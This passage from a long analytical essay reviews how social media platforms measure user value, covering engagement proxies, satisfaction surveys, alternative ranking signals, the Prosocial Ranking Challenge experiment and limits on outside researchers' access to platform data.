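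*Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) applied similar reasoning to clicks and plays at Netflix. The company cares more about plays, but more of the versions tested had significant effects on clicks (about 60%) than on plays (about 25%). In a typical test, with 5 million people in each group, the best blend of the two metrics gave clicks 52% of the weight. With fewer than about 2 million people, clicks got all the weight, and with 25 million they got about 10%.

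Chou's simulations also show why a company shouldn't rely on a proxy alone in a very large test. As the test grew, a company following a rule based on the proxy became more likely to launch a change that had no effect on the main metric, because larger tests detect smaller effects on clicks, including those that lead to no additional plays. Plays were themselves only the main goal of one programme, and Chou notes that only very large tests can detect the effect of most changes to a subscription service on retention.

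Past experiments can also mislead. Suppose a company gives two groups the same product, and by chance one group includes more enthusiasts. That group will click more and return more often. Across hundreds of such comparisons, clicks will seem to predict return visits even though the company changed nothing. Analysts can avoid this by randomly splitting each experiment's users in half, then comparing the effect on clicks in one half with the effect on return visits in the other. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) offers other corrections for the same error.

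*Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) questions whether one relationship can fit every experiment, using data from 196 experiments at DoorDash, a food delivery company. The usual method estimates how people's behaviour changes between the early and late periods and assumes that the effect of a new feature changes in the same way. But orders might rise before a holiday in both the treatment and control groups while the difference between them shrinks. In the DoorDash data, the effects of new features and the behaviour of the control groups followed significantly different trends, which shouldn't happen if the conditions for a surrogate index hold and the relationships are linear.

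Hartog and colleagues therefore forecast the difference between the groups directly. For each new experiment, they find past ones whose effects developed similarly over the first 20 days and use them to predict the effect on day 55. In tests on experiments in chronological order, this method produced smaller errors than methods that forecast the behaviour of each group. They had only daily averages, so they could not compare their method with a surrogate index built from individual users' records.

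Few companies have hundreds of long experiments to learn from, and those they have are not typical because teams usually stop a test early when its effect is very large, whether good or bad, as Sigerson and colleagues note. A proxy can also fail once a team tries to raise it. In one participant's hypothetical example, which illustrates the causal form of Goodhart's law, a company finds that engagement on day 7 predicts engagement on day 60, then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Engagement on day 7 will rise, but the company can no longer rely on the old relationship to forecast engagement on day 60.

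### Early results that reversed

Most participants in the workshop thought it was rare for a change to help in the short run and hurt in the long run, or the reverse. Microsoft had looked for an experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction and had not found one. The participants named three kinds of exception: changes to the quality or relevance of content, games that push players to spend more, and some tests of prices. The first kind matters most for ranking. Cunningham and colleagues describe the first three cases in the table, and Sigerson and colleagues the fourth:

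| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube added watch time to clicks as a goal in 2012 | Clicks fell | Retention rose |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks | Watch time had recovered by three months and rose above that of a holdout |
| Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking for a random group | Most measures of activity were higher after one month, with about 0.4% more posts seen | Overall activity was lower after two years |
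| Facebook sent people only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent was higher after a year |

The evidence for the 2012 change is the weakest. It comes from YouTube's own account, which compares two different metrics, and retention could have risen for other reasons as the service grew. The tabloid case is more persuasive because the same metric fell and then recovered, and because YouTube had a holdout for comparison. People may have missed the tabloid videos at first and then found more videos they liked. A company that decided after two or three weeks would probably have put the tabloid videos back.

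On Facebook, the terms that mattered most were penalties for clickbait and for links to pages crowded with advertisements. After a month, removing these penalties looked like a small improvement. Random assignment makes it unlikely that outside events caused the later decline. However, Facebook kept changing its ranking over the two years, so the final comparison may reflect those changes as well as the original removal.

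These cases don't show that reversals are common. Companies and researchers are more likely to publicise a surprising reversal than an effect that stayed the same. On the other hand, a team is likely to abandon a change that initially reduces watch time, so nobody learns whether it would have helped in the long run. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that there is little systematic evidence either way.

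An effect can keep its direction but change enough in size to alter a decision. Pinterest tested a badge that alerts people to something new, and the increase in daily active users shrank from 7% to 2.5% over more than a year. At Pandora, extra advertising could have more than twice the effect after a year that it had after two months. On social media, a ranking change can take about a month to produce half of its eventual effect on daily active users. If the effect builds at a steadily slowing rate, a two-week test will detect less than 30% of the eventual total.

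Short tests also include too many heavy users. Someone who opens an app twice a year will probably miss the test, though a better product might have brought her back.

### Why satisfaction surveys miss most changes

A company could avoid some of this guesswork by asking people in both groups how satisfied they are with the service. Cunningham and colleagues report that two of the platforms at the earlier workshop ran such surveys, but most ranking changes had effects on satisfaction too small to detect reliably. An internal Facebook document from 2020 described such measures as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

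The reason is largely arithmetic. By the usual standards for an experiment, a company needs roughly

answers per group = 16 × variance ÷ (effect)²

Suppose 30% of users choose the highest level of satisfaction in a survey, and a change raises that share by 0.5%, to 30.15%, as Facebook's switch to "meaningful social interactions" did. The company would need about 1.5 million answers in each group of an experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one person in fifty answers the survey, it would have to ask about 75 million people per group. Clicks can be counted without a survey, and a single change often moves them by much more than 0.5%.

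Small changes are also hard to judge separately because, by the same formula, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many answers. Ten changes that each help a little could add up to a clear improvement in a holdout comparison, even if none of them would have passed its own test.

Averages can also hide a large effect on a few people. A 1% average improvement might be a 10% improvement for a tenth of users and none for the rest. Diet videos may be harmless for most viewers but bad for someone with an eating disorder, and that harm would barely change the average in a survey of all users.

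Narrow survey questions work better than broad ones. Instagram found that hiding like counts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2%, but it detected no change in general well-being. Some platforms ask people about their last session when they next open the app, which ties the answer to a recent experience. But this survey reaches only people who come back, so the average answer could improve if a change to the app drives away the least satisfied users.

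### Retention and habit

Retention counts everyone who comes back, including people who never answer surveys, and it may reveal disappointment that clicks miss. Those are good grounds for preferring it to clicks, but people return for many reasons. Pinterest's badge was still raising daily active users after a year, though it didn't make any post better. Some people may have been glad of the reminder, and others may have opened the app just to clear the badge.

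Habit can also raise retention without any prompt. Someone who opens an app whenever she waits for a bus counts as a retained user even if she would rather have read a book. A company can exclude visits that follow a notification, but it can't easily separate her visits from those of a person who looks forward to using the app. People use ranked feeds more in long experiments, which is evidence that the feeds give them a reason to return, but that reason may be partly habit.

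Sessions are probably a better guide for a search engine than for a social feed. A person usually searches because she needs something, and she can try another search engine within seconds. On a social network, her friends may keep her coming back even if the feed gets worse.

Retention can also conflict with a company's other aims. Demoting clickbait tends to help retention, but Cunningham writes that showing less abuse, nudity or hyper-partisan politics often hurts it. A company that judged every change by retention alone would tend to keep its penalties for clickbait and drop those for abuse. Some users want the sensitive material, so lower retention may partly reflect a real loss to them. But retention does not reflect the harm to targets of abuse unless they leave.

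## Ranking by other signals

A company that trusts neither clicks nor retention can rank by complaints, predicted survey answers, quality ratings, approval from opposing groups, or values that users choose for themselves. These are also proxies, because each depends on assumptions about what people mean by an action or an answer, and those assumptions can fail, as they do for clicks.

### One trusted signal

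A retweet is probably better evidence than a click that someone valued a post, but engineers who set ranking weights by hand have to guess how much better. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* estimates the difference instead. The researchers studied notifications that Twitter sent to recommend tweets. They treated value as a hidden yes-or-no fact about each notification and linked it to one signal they trusted, the "See less often" button, by assuming that users never press it on a notification they value.

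Suppose users press the button on 4% of the items they don't value and on none of the items they do. Then

share valued = 1 − (press rate among items with a given action ÷ 4%)

If users press the button on 1% of the items they clicked, 75% of the clicked items had value to them. If they press it on 0.2% of the items they retweeted, 95% of the retweeted items had value. A retweet therefore counts for more than a click, and engineers don't have to choose how much more.

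The 4% also depends on an assumption, because nobody can observe which items people valued. If users press the button on 2% of all items and value half of the items, the rate among the other half must be 4%. The researchers also assumed that people valued half of the items. If users valued 80% instead, the rate among the rest would be 10%, and the estimates would rise to 90% for clicks and 98% for retweets. The actions would still rank in the same order, so the method is more reliable for comparing signals than for estimating how many items people valued.

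The full model has three conditions. The button must provide information about value whatever else the user did. Pressing it must not lead to other actions that the model counts. A press must also be equally strong evidence whether or not the person opened the tweet first.

One version of the model gave implausible results because people often click on a notification to find out what it is and only then press "See less often". The model took their clicks as a sign of dislike. In the example, suppose people press the button on 2.8% of clicked items. With a rate of 4% for unvalued items, only 30% of the clicked items had value. But if the rate is 8% among unvalued items that people have clicked, the share with value is 65%. Allowing for these clicks made a similar difference to the estimates for Twitter:

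| Action | Estimated share valued, ignoring clicks before a press | Estimated share valued, allowing for them |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked the notification | 32% | 65% |
| Watched a video in the tweet | 25% | 77% |
| Followed a link in the tweet | 32% | 84% |
| Replied | 57% | 93% |
| Liked | 67% | 95% |
| Retweeted | 72% | 96% |

The model can also account for combinations of actions, which is impossible with a fixed weight for each action. A long stay in the app implied a 91% chance of value if the person opened the notification from her phone's home screen, but only 64% if she was already in the app when she clicked it.

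To make this correction, the researchers had to estimate how often people click on notifications they value. They compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones an algorithm had chosen, and assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the others. They warn that this method is rough. If the algorithm had learned to attract clicks, its notifications would get more of them for reasons unrelated to value, but those clicks would still count as signs of value in the model.

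The researchers did not judge the model by whether it raised engagement, since they wanted to measure something else. They used a standard handbook on psychological and educational testing, which lists five kinds of evidence for validity:

- Content: whether the recorded actions cover enough of what "value" means. A platform that records only clicks would fail.
- Thought processes: whether people act for the reasons the designers assume. Some Twitter users liked tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation.
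- Internal structure: whether the signals relate to one another as expected.
- Relations with other measures: whether the estimates predict, for example, what people say in surveys.
- Consequences: whether more users complain or leave once the company ranks by the measure.

The researchers tested only the internal structure. The final estimates put the actions in a sensible order, but that is weak support because they had corrected the model after seeing estimates that looked wrong.

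A more serious weakness is that few people use such buttons, and those who do may differ from those who don't. If the keenest retweeters don't know the button exists, the model will count everything they retweet as valued, including tweets they share to mock. The small number of presses needn't matter in itself on a large service. Even 10,000 retweeted notifications with a press rate of 0.2% would produce about 20 presses, enough to put the share of those notifications that people valued between roughly 93% and 97%.

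The choice of button also determines what "value" means. Someone who enjoys arguing may send a furious reply to a tweet but not press the button because she wants more to argue with, and the model will count that tweet as valued. In the later study of X users' personal values, however, replies matched people's values much less closely than likes did.

### Predicted survey answers

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe already used item-level surveys in ranking. YouTube asks some viewers what they thought of a video, then trains a model on their answers to predict how other viewers would have answered. Jonathan Stray, one of Cunningham's co-authors, told Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that the technology is the same as for predicting clicks and that the difficulty is getting enough answers.

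*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese video company Kuaishou surveys its viewers. The question "Are you satisfied with this video?" appears below the video, and viewers can answer "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain" with one tap while the video keeps playing. Kuaishou shows the question on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of the viewers who see it respond, so it gets fewer than one answer per 10,000 views.

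If engineers trained a single model on clicks and questionnaire answers together, the clicks would outweigh the answers. Kuaishou therefore adds a small set of parameters that learns only from the answers. These parameters can use what the main model has learned from behaviour but cannot change it. A further training step uses pairs of videos that drew different answers to adjust the main model to favour the more satisfying video. The main model still produces the ranking that viewers see.

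The company compared this system with its existing one for seven days in two parts of its service:

| Measure | Change in the first part | Change in the second part |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Videos forwarded | +2.18% | +2.05% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.04% | +0.04% |

Satisfaction and watch time both rose, but the new system also had a more flexible design, and some of the extra viewing may have come from better predictions in general. Kuaishou also used the same question to train the system and to measure satisfaction. People who swipe away at once never see it, because it appears only after seven seconds or half of the video.

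Li and colleagues compared viewers' survey answers with their behaviour. Dissatisfied viewers had watched and interacted with the video less than they usually did, and satisfied viewers had done so more. The answers were therefore not random, but a survey that always agreed with behaviour would add no information. The most useful answers come from people who watched to the end and still said they were dissatisfied, and this comparison can't confirm that those answers are right.

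Ranking by predicted survey answers can also improve outcomes the survey doesn't cover. In a 15-day test at Facebook in 2020, adding predicted "worth your time" answers to the ranking of political posts reduced views of misinformation by 12%. The evidence on retention is weaker. Several platforms reported at the workshop that predictions from at least one of their surveys correlated with long-term retention, but this depended on the survey's wording, and Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for the link.

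### Controls that few people use

Controls such as "see less like this" and topic filters let people say what they want without waiting for a survey, but most people never use them. According to research from 2022, between 1% and 10% of Twitter users had switched off the ranked feed. Internal Meta documents from the same year describe young users who found it "overwhelming" to change their notification settings.

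One platform at the workshop found that measures such as showing a control on every item could raise participation up to tenfold. Facebook put a small X in the corner of each post so that users could remove it from their feed. In 2022 it trained a model on these removals to predict dislike, and added the predictions to its ranking. More people then said that posts were worth their time (+3.3%) or helped them understand political issues (+3.9%), and the prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8% to 10%.

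These results suggest that a company can use feedback from the few people who use a control to improve the feed for everyone else. A click on the X is still ambiguous. A person may remove a post because it is false, because she has seen it before or because it reminds her of a former boyfriend. Only the first reason is a judgement of quality. Facebook got better evidence by looking for accounts that drew negative reactions from many different kinds of people.

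Several workshop participants hoped that people would soon tell an AI assistant, in their own words, what they want. Others doubted that people who don't press a button to indicate their preferences would describe them in writing.

### Quality scores and approval across groups

To use quality scores, a company has to decide what counts as good. Google gives its paid raters a long public guide to judging search results. LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice", and YouTube predicts whether a video is authoritative or sensational. Facebook has used professional raters and indirect signs, such as how much search traffic a page receives.

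Indirect signs of quality are easy to collect but can mislead. A local newspaper may have little search traffic because it is new, while an established gossip site may have a lot. Human ratings measure quality more directly, but a rater who finds a video about carburettors dull may be a poor judge of how useful it is to a mechanic. Demoting clickbait and similar material has raised retention in long experiments, but that doesn't mean every quality score measures quality well.

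Another approach, called bridging-based ranking, favors posts liked by people who usually disagree with each other. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 2% of Republicans like Post A, while 25% of each party like Post B. With equal numbers of each party, 31% of people like A and 25% like B, so ranking by total likes puts A first. Ranking by the share of likes in whichever party likes the post less puts B first, because B has 25% and A has 2%.

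In a 2020 study, Facebook found that comments that engaged a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality than comments that engaged only one side. They contained less bullying and more helpful and respectful language. Twitter used the same idea to choose which of its users' fact-checking notes to display. In 2022, its researchers found that notes supported by people who usually disagreed scored higher for helpfulness and for correcting false information.

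However, both sides can share a false belief, and a true report that embarrasses one party may never win that party's approval. The choice of groups also matters, because a system that looks for agreement between Democrats and Republicans will do nothing for a small religious minority that both dislike.

### Values that users choose

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) let people specify what they want in more general terms, using the same 19 basic values as the study of X users described earlier. A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 for how strongly it supports each value. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the system multiplies each score by the matching weight and adds up the results.

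If someone gives caring a weight of 1 and wealth a weight of −0.5, a post about volunteers that scores 6 for caring gets 6 points. A post about a lavish charity dinner that scores 4 for caring and 6 for wealth gets 4 − 3 = 1 point. The language model's labels differed from the consensus of human raters by 0.95 points on average, compared with 1.07 points for individual raters.

The researchers then tested whether people could tell which feed reflected a value. In the first experiment, 141 X users compared two feeds made from their own recommended posts, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they held strongly. They identified the value-ranked feed 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They succeeded 90% of the time when the value was caring, but 47% when it was avoiding upsetting others. In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves. Those who changed one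 value recognised their feed 73% of the time, and those who changed more than one recognised it 62% of the time.

People could therefore see that the system had responded, at least when their instructions were simple. The two experiments didn't establish whether people preferred the resulting feed. Someone who asks for tradition may recognise that the feed is full of it and still quickly get bored. Each person also used the system in only one session.

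The 47 people who could adjust all 19 values tended to choose weights that matched their answers to a questionnaire about their values, with an average correlation of 0.39. They had completed the questionnaire shortly beforehand and been told to create a feed that matched their values, so their weights may reflect their ideals rather than what they would enjoy.

The order of posts in feeds ranked by people's chosen values was almost unrelated to X's order, with an average rank correlation of 0.06. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues take this as evidence that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. But X had already selected these posts from a much larger pool, which weakens correlations among those that remain. A correlation near zero also means X's order neither favoured nor opposed people's chosen values, which is a milder fault than promoting what they reject.

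### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Very few experiments have tested alternatives like these on real platforms for long. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five at once, without the platforms' help. A browser extension intercepted the posts that Facebook, X and Reddit sent to people's computers and changed the selection or order before they appeared. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, through the American presidential election and its aftermath. The researchers assigned 9,386 people at random to a control group or one of five rankings, three of which they had chosen through a competition:

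- Uprank Bridging moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, as judged by a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic did the same and also moved down insults, threats, moral outrage and similar material.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced political posts with surprising ones, such as a well-known liberal expressing doubts about immigration.
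- Diverse Approval replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable, interesting and engaging.
- Add News inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets across the political spectrum, matched to topics the person had been seeing.

The main target was affective polarisation, or how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The researchers measured it with ratings from 0 to 100 and questions about having friends in each party. They measured experience by asking whether people had recently learned something useful on each platform, made a meaningful connection there, seen something bad for the world or had something affect them negatively.

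The table shows the effects compared with the control group. Bold figures are statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

| Ranking | Polarisation (SD) | Reported experience (SD) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **−0.37** | **+0.48** | **−0.22** |
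| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **−0.46** | **+0.36** | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | **−0.51** | +0.01 |
| Add News | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | **−0.38** | +0.19 | −0.04 |

Across all five rankings, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties, about 40 points, narrowed by 1.5 points. This gap has been growing by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the change would undo about two and a half years of growth. People became slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own.

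An effect this small could be due to chance. The researchers had ten main outcomes, and if those were independent and nothing had worked, at least one would have been significant at the 5% level about 40% of the time. But they had specified the outcomes in advance, and all five rankings moved polarisation in the same direction. Two earlier experiments had found similar reductions, of 2.1 points and about 1 point. Trust in other people rose slightly, but well-being, empathy for the other party, support for political violence and knowledge of the news did not detectably change.

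In the headline results, time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. Participants averaged about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook, 3 on X and 2 on Reddit on the computers in the study, so the changes were around 7% to 11%. The headline figures nearly match the estimates for the two bridging rankings alone, probably because those rankings started a month before the others and the method gave the control group the bridging rankings' start date. A simple average of the five separate estimates gives −0.29 minutes on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X, although Diverse Approval reduced time on X.

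Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform's existing ranking doesn't always achieve the best balance between business and social goals. The results for X support this, since four of the rankings appeared to increase use while polarisation fell. The researchers could not explain why X differed from the other two platforms.

Reported experiences got slightly worse, by 0.038 SD on average, mostly because of the Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankings. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a summary of the results from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, suggests that the rankings needed more testing with users or that news about the other side is depressing. These two rankings also inserted posts from accounts people had not chosen to follow. People given the Challenging Stereotypes ranking spent more time on X but reported worse experiences across the three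 platforms, so time spent would have been a poor measure of their satisfaction.

The classifiers also had validity problems. Jigsaw's measure of nuance mostly detected long comments, so the researchers removed it. They did not systematically check the language model's predictions of what both parties would value. The weak results for Diverse Approval may therefore reflect poor predictions and don't show that real approval from both parties is a bad signal.

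The sample also has limits. The researchers contacted more than 250,000 people to recruit participants, who had to do at least 30% of their social media use on a computer. Only 3,739 people completed the final survey, though the response rate was similar in every group.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge predicts larger effects if a platform adopted such rankings, because the rankings would also apply on phones, and people who became less hostile would share less hostile material. Writers would also have a reason to change what they post. They might write more thoughtful posts, but they might also learn to add a personal story and a compassionate phrase to attacks that are otherwise unchanged. An experiment that changes what a few thousand people see can't show which response would be more common.

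### Who decides what is good for people

Hendrix suggested to Stray and Ravi Iyer, a former Meta employee, that platforms using such methods are making "social engineering decisions". Iyer answered that "not making a choice is still a choice". He argued that there is nothing natural about ranking political or health posts by engagement, and that doing so tends to turn them into entertainment. The parking complaint in the earlier example supports his argument, since it ranked first only because the company gave replies so much weight.

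Iyer's answer shows that engagement ranking isn't neutral, but it doesn't justify any particular alternative. Some alternatives give the user's judgement more weight than others. A feed ranked by predictions of a user's survey answers relies on that judgement, although the company writes the question. A quality score can override it, for instance by demoting tabloid videos that the user enjoys and doesn't regret watching.

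The Prosocial Ranking Challenge went further by trying to change how people feel about their political opponents. Participants had agreed to take part in research, but ordinary platform users would not have asked for this, and some would object to feeling less warmly towards their own party. Stray and colleagues say they want to make conflict constructive, not to end it or enforce agreement. That is a reasonable public goal, but a company that pursues it should say so and not describe the result as what users want.

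User satisfaction isn't a sufficient basis for every ranking decision either. A man may enjoy posts that harass his neighbour, but her interests count even if she never opens the app, so the company has grounds to demote those posts whatever he says in a survey. The case for demoting a post is weaker when it affects only the person reading it.

Letting people choose their own ranking would not fully avoid the problem because, as Stray pointed out to Hendrix, most people stick with the default. Even a system built around choice needs rules. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far users can suppress values they dislike, so that they don't see only views they agree with. Such a limit would again put a designer's judgement above the user's.

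Some members of the Challenge team are now building similar feeds for Bluesky, a social network where people can choose their own ranking. Because people choose these feeds, the objection about consent doesn't apply. But the feeds will mostly reach people who already want less hostility and who may have the least to gain.

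## What researchers outside the companies can check

No university researcher could have repeated Facebook's 2020 comparison of posts' reach with users' survey answers, because the company published neither the answers nor the reach of ordinary posts. Most claims about engagement signals are hard to check from outside for similar reasons. A full check of how well a signal measures satisfaction needs five kinds of data:

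- What each user was shown, including the posts she scrolled past.
- The predicted scores and the weights.
- What the user did, such as clicking, replying or leaving.
- Survey answers about whether she was glad to have seen the post.
- Random assignment to different versions of the ranking.

A public like count is a total that doesn't reflect how often the platform showed the post. Suppose two posts have 900 likes each, but the platform showed one 10,000 times and the other 300,000 times. Then 9% of showings led to a like for the first post and 0.3% for the second. Some services also display view counts, which let researchers calculate this rate. But the ranking system chose those viewers, often because it predicted they would like the post, so the rate is weak evidence of how other people would have reacted.

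Outsiders can get some of the five kinds of data in several ways:

| Source | What users saw | Scores and weights | What users did | Survey answers | Random assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public pages | No | No | Totals only | No | No |
| Browser extension | On computers | No | On computers | Yes | Yes |
| Data donated by users | Sometimes | No | Yes | If researchers ask | No |
| Leaked documents | Summaries | Some | Summaries | Summaries | Summaries |
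| Published code | No | Weights, but not users' scores | No | No | No |
| Joint study with a company | Yes | If the company agrees | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Researchers working without a company's help can't obtain the predicted scores for real users or the thousands of candidate posts that the system rejected. Without that data, they can't establish how engagement relates to quality among all the posts a feed could have shown. They also can't test a company's statement that its predictions of survey answers improve retention, because they would need the predictions, the answers and months of visit records. Finally, they can't keep a holdout group for years, or change the rewards for every publisher in a country to see how publishers respond.

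They can check whether people want the posts that ranking puts in front of them, as Milli and colleagues did on Twitter.

### How access narrowed

Much of the early research on social media used Twitter because academics could download its posts in bulk for free. They did so through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program request data from another. Boutopoulou (2026) notes in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that the company withdrew free academic access in 2023.

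The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), a ruling against X, describes the paid plans that replaced it. The cheapest plan that allowed downloads cost $100 a month and covered 10,000 posts, which is about what users write in three seconds if they write 300 million posts a day. The next plan cost $5,000 a month, and the largest started at $42,000 a month. Researchers paid the same prices as businesses.

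Researchers stopped or cancelled more than 100 projects, including some with European Union grants, between April and November 2023. The European Commission took this figure from a researcher's survey and regards it as conservative. Regaining access later would not have let researchers recover everything they had missed, because posts containing disinformation or hate speech often disappear within weeks.

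In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that thousands of civil society groups had used to follow public posts and see how many likes, comments and shares they received. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, adds the number of times people viewed a post. But researchers have to apply for access and do most of their analysis in a controlled online environment. Commercial newsrooms don't qualify, so their reporters can't switch to it if they used CrowdTangle to see which stories were spreading each morning.

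Researchers can also collect public posts by scraping, in which a program loads web pages and saves what they display. X's terms have prohibited scraping without written permission since September 2023. In November 2024 the company added a charge of $15,000 per million posts for anyone who views more than a million posts in a day. A university lawyer may advise against a project because of these terms, even if a court might never enforce them against an academic. X also sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had published research critical of the company. A judge dismissed the suit in March 2024, but by then the group had spent months defending itself.

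Even unrestricted scraping would recover only what a page displays. It would restore the public totals researchers lost in 2023, but it would not reveal who saw a post, why the system showed it to them or what they thought of it.

### Browser extensions and donated data

A browser extension comes closest to a full check without the company's cooperation. The one Stray and colleagues used in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge captured the first 30 to 50 items a platform sent to a participant's computer. Over six months it recorded 196 million items that participants saw, 84 million engagement actions, and 1.2 million posts and comments they wrote. It also placed one survey question in their feeds each week. The study used random assignment as well, so the researchers had everything on the list except the platforms' scores and weights.

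The data cover only social media use on computers, although many people use social media mainly on their phones. Participants had to do at least 30% of their social media use on a computer, so someone at that minimum still saw the platform's usual ranking for the other 70%. If the effect of a new ranking is proportional to how much someone uses it, the measured effect on that person would be only 30% of the full effect.

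Volunteers also differ from other users. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 were eligible for the analysis because they kept it for at least a week and completed a survey. Of these, 62% were Democrats or leaned Democratic. Random assignment still allows a fair comparison between rankings within the group, but Republicans, phone users or people who would never install such software might react differently. The people most worried about privacy are probably missing from every study of this kind.

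Researchers can assign people to a ranking more simply when the platform already lets users choose one. Gauthier and colleagues paid X users to stay on one of its two feeds, which required no access to X's systems. But this method only works for settings that users can change. X doesn't let users halve the weight of replies, so researchers can't use payments to test the weight that put the parking complaint above the holiday photograph.

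Users can also download a copy of their own data and give it to researchers. EU data protection law gives them a right to this copy. Unlike an extension, the download can cover years of past activity and use on phones. But the company decides what the file contains and how to organise it. The file may list every post a user liked but not the ones they scrolled past, which is also a weakness of public like counts. Researchers can ask users what they thought of a video they watched months ago, but users may not remember it.

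Boutopoulou, the lead author of a report by a British taskforce, describes data donation as fragmented and largely retrospective. The report recommends standard formats first and a continuous flow of data later. A continuous flow would let researchers survey people soon after they saw a post. The sample would still consist of volunteers, and their friends' posts would need protection because the friends haven't agreed to take part.

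### Leaked documents and published code

Leaks provide results that outsiders couldn't produce. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, copied thousands of internal documents that became public in 2021. Cunningham and colleagues' account of ranking signals relies on such documents for many of its findings, including those on an early experiment with a mostly chronological feed and on the relationship between reach and survey answers. Court cases have supplied other results, such as figures on how many Instagram users hid their like counts.

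The documents are usually memos and slides that summarise an analysis, without the data behind it. A reader who suspects that family photographs explain Facebook's result about reach can't rerun the comparison without them. The selection of documents can also mislead. Someone who leaks papers because she believes the company is doing harm will look for evidence of harm, and lawyers look for whatever helps their side. The company can release documents that support its side, but it too can choose which ones.

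These weaknesses affect some claims more than others. A memo that records the weight of an angry reaction as five points is good evidence that Facebook used that weight. One analyst's statement in a memo that the weight made publishers nastier is much weaker evidence that it did, because other analysts at the company may have disagreed.

The ranking code that X published in 2023 and 2026 lets outsiders check some claims directly. Anyone can see that the formula gives a predicted reply more weight than a predicted like. Programmers can also look for mistakes and trace how a post gets from the candidate stage to the feed.

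Outside researchers can't calculate the scores behind a particular user's feed, because the scores also depend on her history and other users' histories, which X can't publish. In the earlier example, the complaint ranked first because the model predicted a 3% chance of a reply. With a 1% chance, it would have ranked below the photograph under the same weights. Researchers therefore can't tell from the weights alone which kinds of posts the system favours, let alone whether users are satisfied with them.

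Outsiders also have to trust that the published code matches what X runs. An extension could help them check this. If X raised the weight of replies in its published code, posts that draw many replies should become more common in volunteers' feeds soon afterwards. If they didn't, that would be a reason for suspicion, though a simultaneous change in the prediction models could hide the effect.

### Joint studies with the companies

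A company that cooperates can provide all five kinds of data. The largest such project included the chronological-feed experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. Academics and Meta staff designed the studies together, and Meta ran the experiments and handled the raw data. The academics took no money from Meta and had final control over the content of their papers.

Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as an independent rapporteur. In *Independence by Permission* (*Science*, 2023), he concluded that the research was rigorous and trustworthy but that the arrangement should not be a model for later projects. The academics were independent only because Meta allowed them to be, and they relied on its staff to tell them what data existed.

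During the experiment, Facebook used emergency measures to limit misinformation around the election. In a 2024 letter to Science, Bagchi and colleagues reported that the share of views going to untrustworthy news sources fell by about a quarter while these measures were active. They argued that the experiment had therefore compared the chronological feed with a ranked feed that showed less untrustworthy news than usual, so readers could wrongly conclude that the ordinary algorithm also reduced misinformation.

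A rough calculation suggests how much the emergency measures could matter. In the experiment, the chronological feed raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by 69% relative to the ranked feed. Suppose the measures had cut that share by a quarter, in the ranked feed only, for the whole experiment. Without them, the ranked feed's share would have been 1 ÷ 0.75 = 1.33 times as high, and the increase would have been 27% (1.69 ÷ 1.33 = 1.27) instead of 69%. The measures did not cover the whole period, so the true correction is probably smaller.

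Guess and colleagues stood by their results. Their original paper had warned that results from one election might not apply to other periods. Random assignment supports a fair comparison of the two feeds as they were in late 2020, but it doesn't guarantee that either feed was typical. Only the company could have repeated the experiment in a quieter year.

Data from a company can also be wrong. Through a partnership called Social Science One, Facebook gave academics a large set of data on how users had viewed and shared web links. In September 2021 the company admitted that the data left out about half of its American users, because it included only those whose political leanings Facebook could infer from their activity. Someone who used the site mainly to swap gardening tips would probably have been missing, so the data could have exaggerated the role of politics in what people shared.

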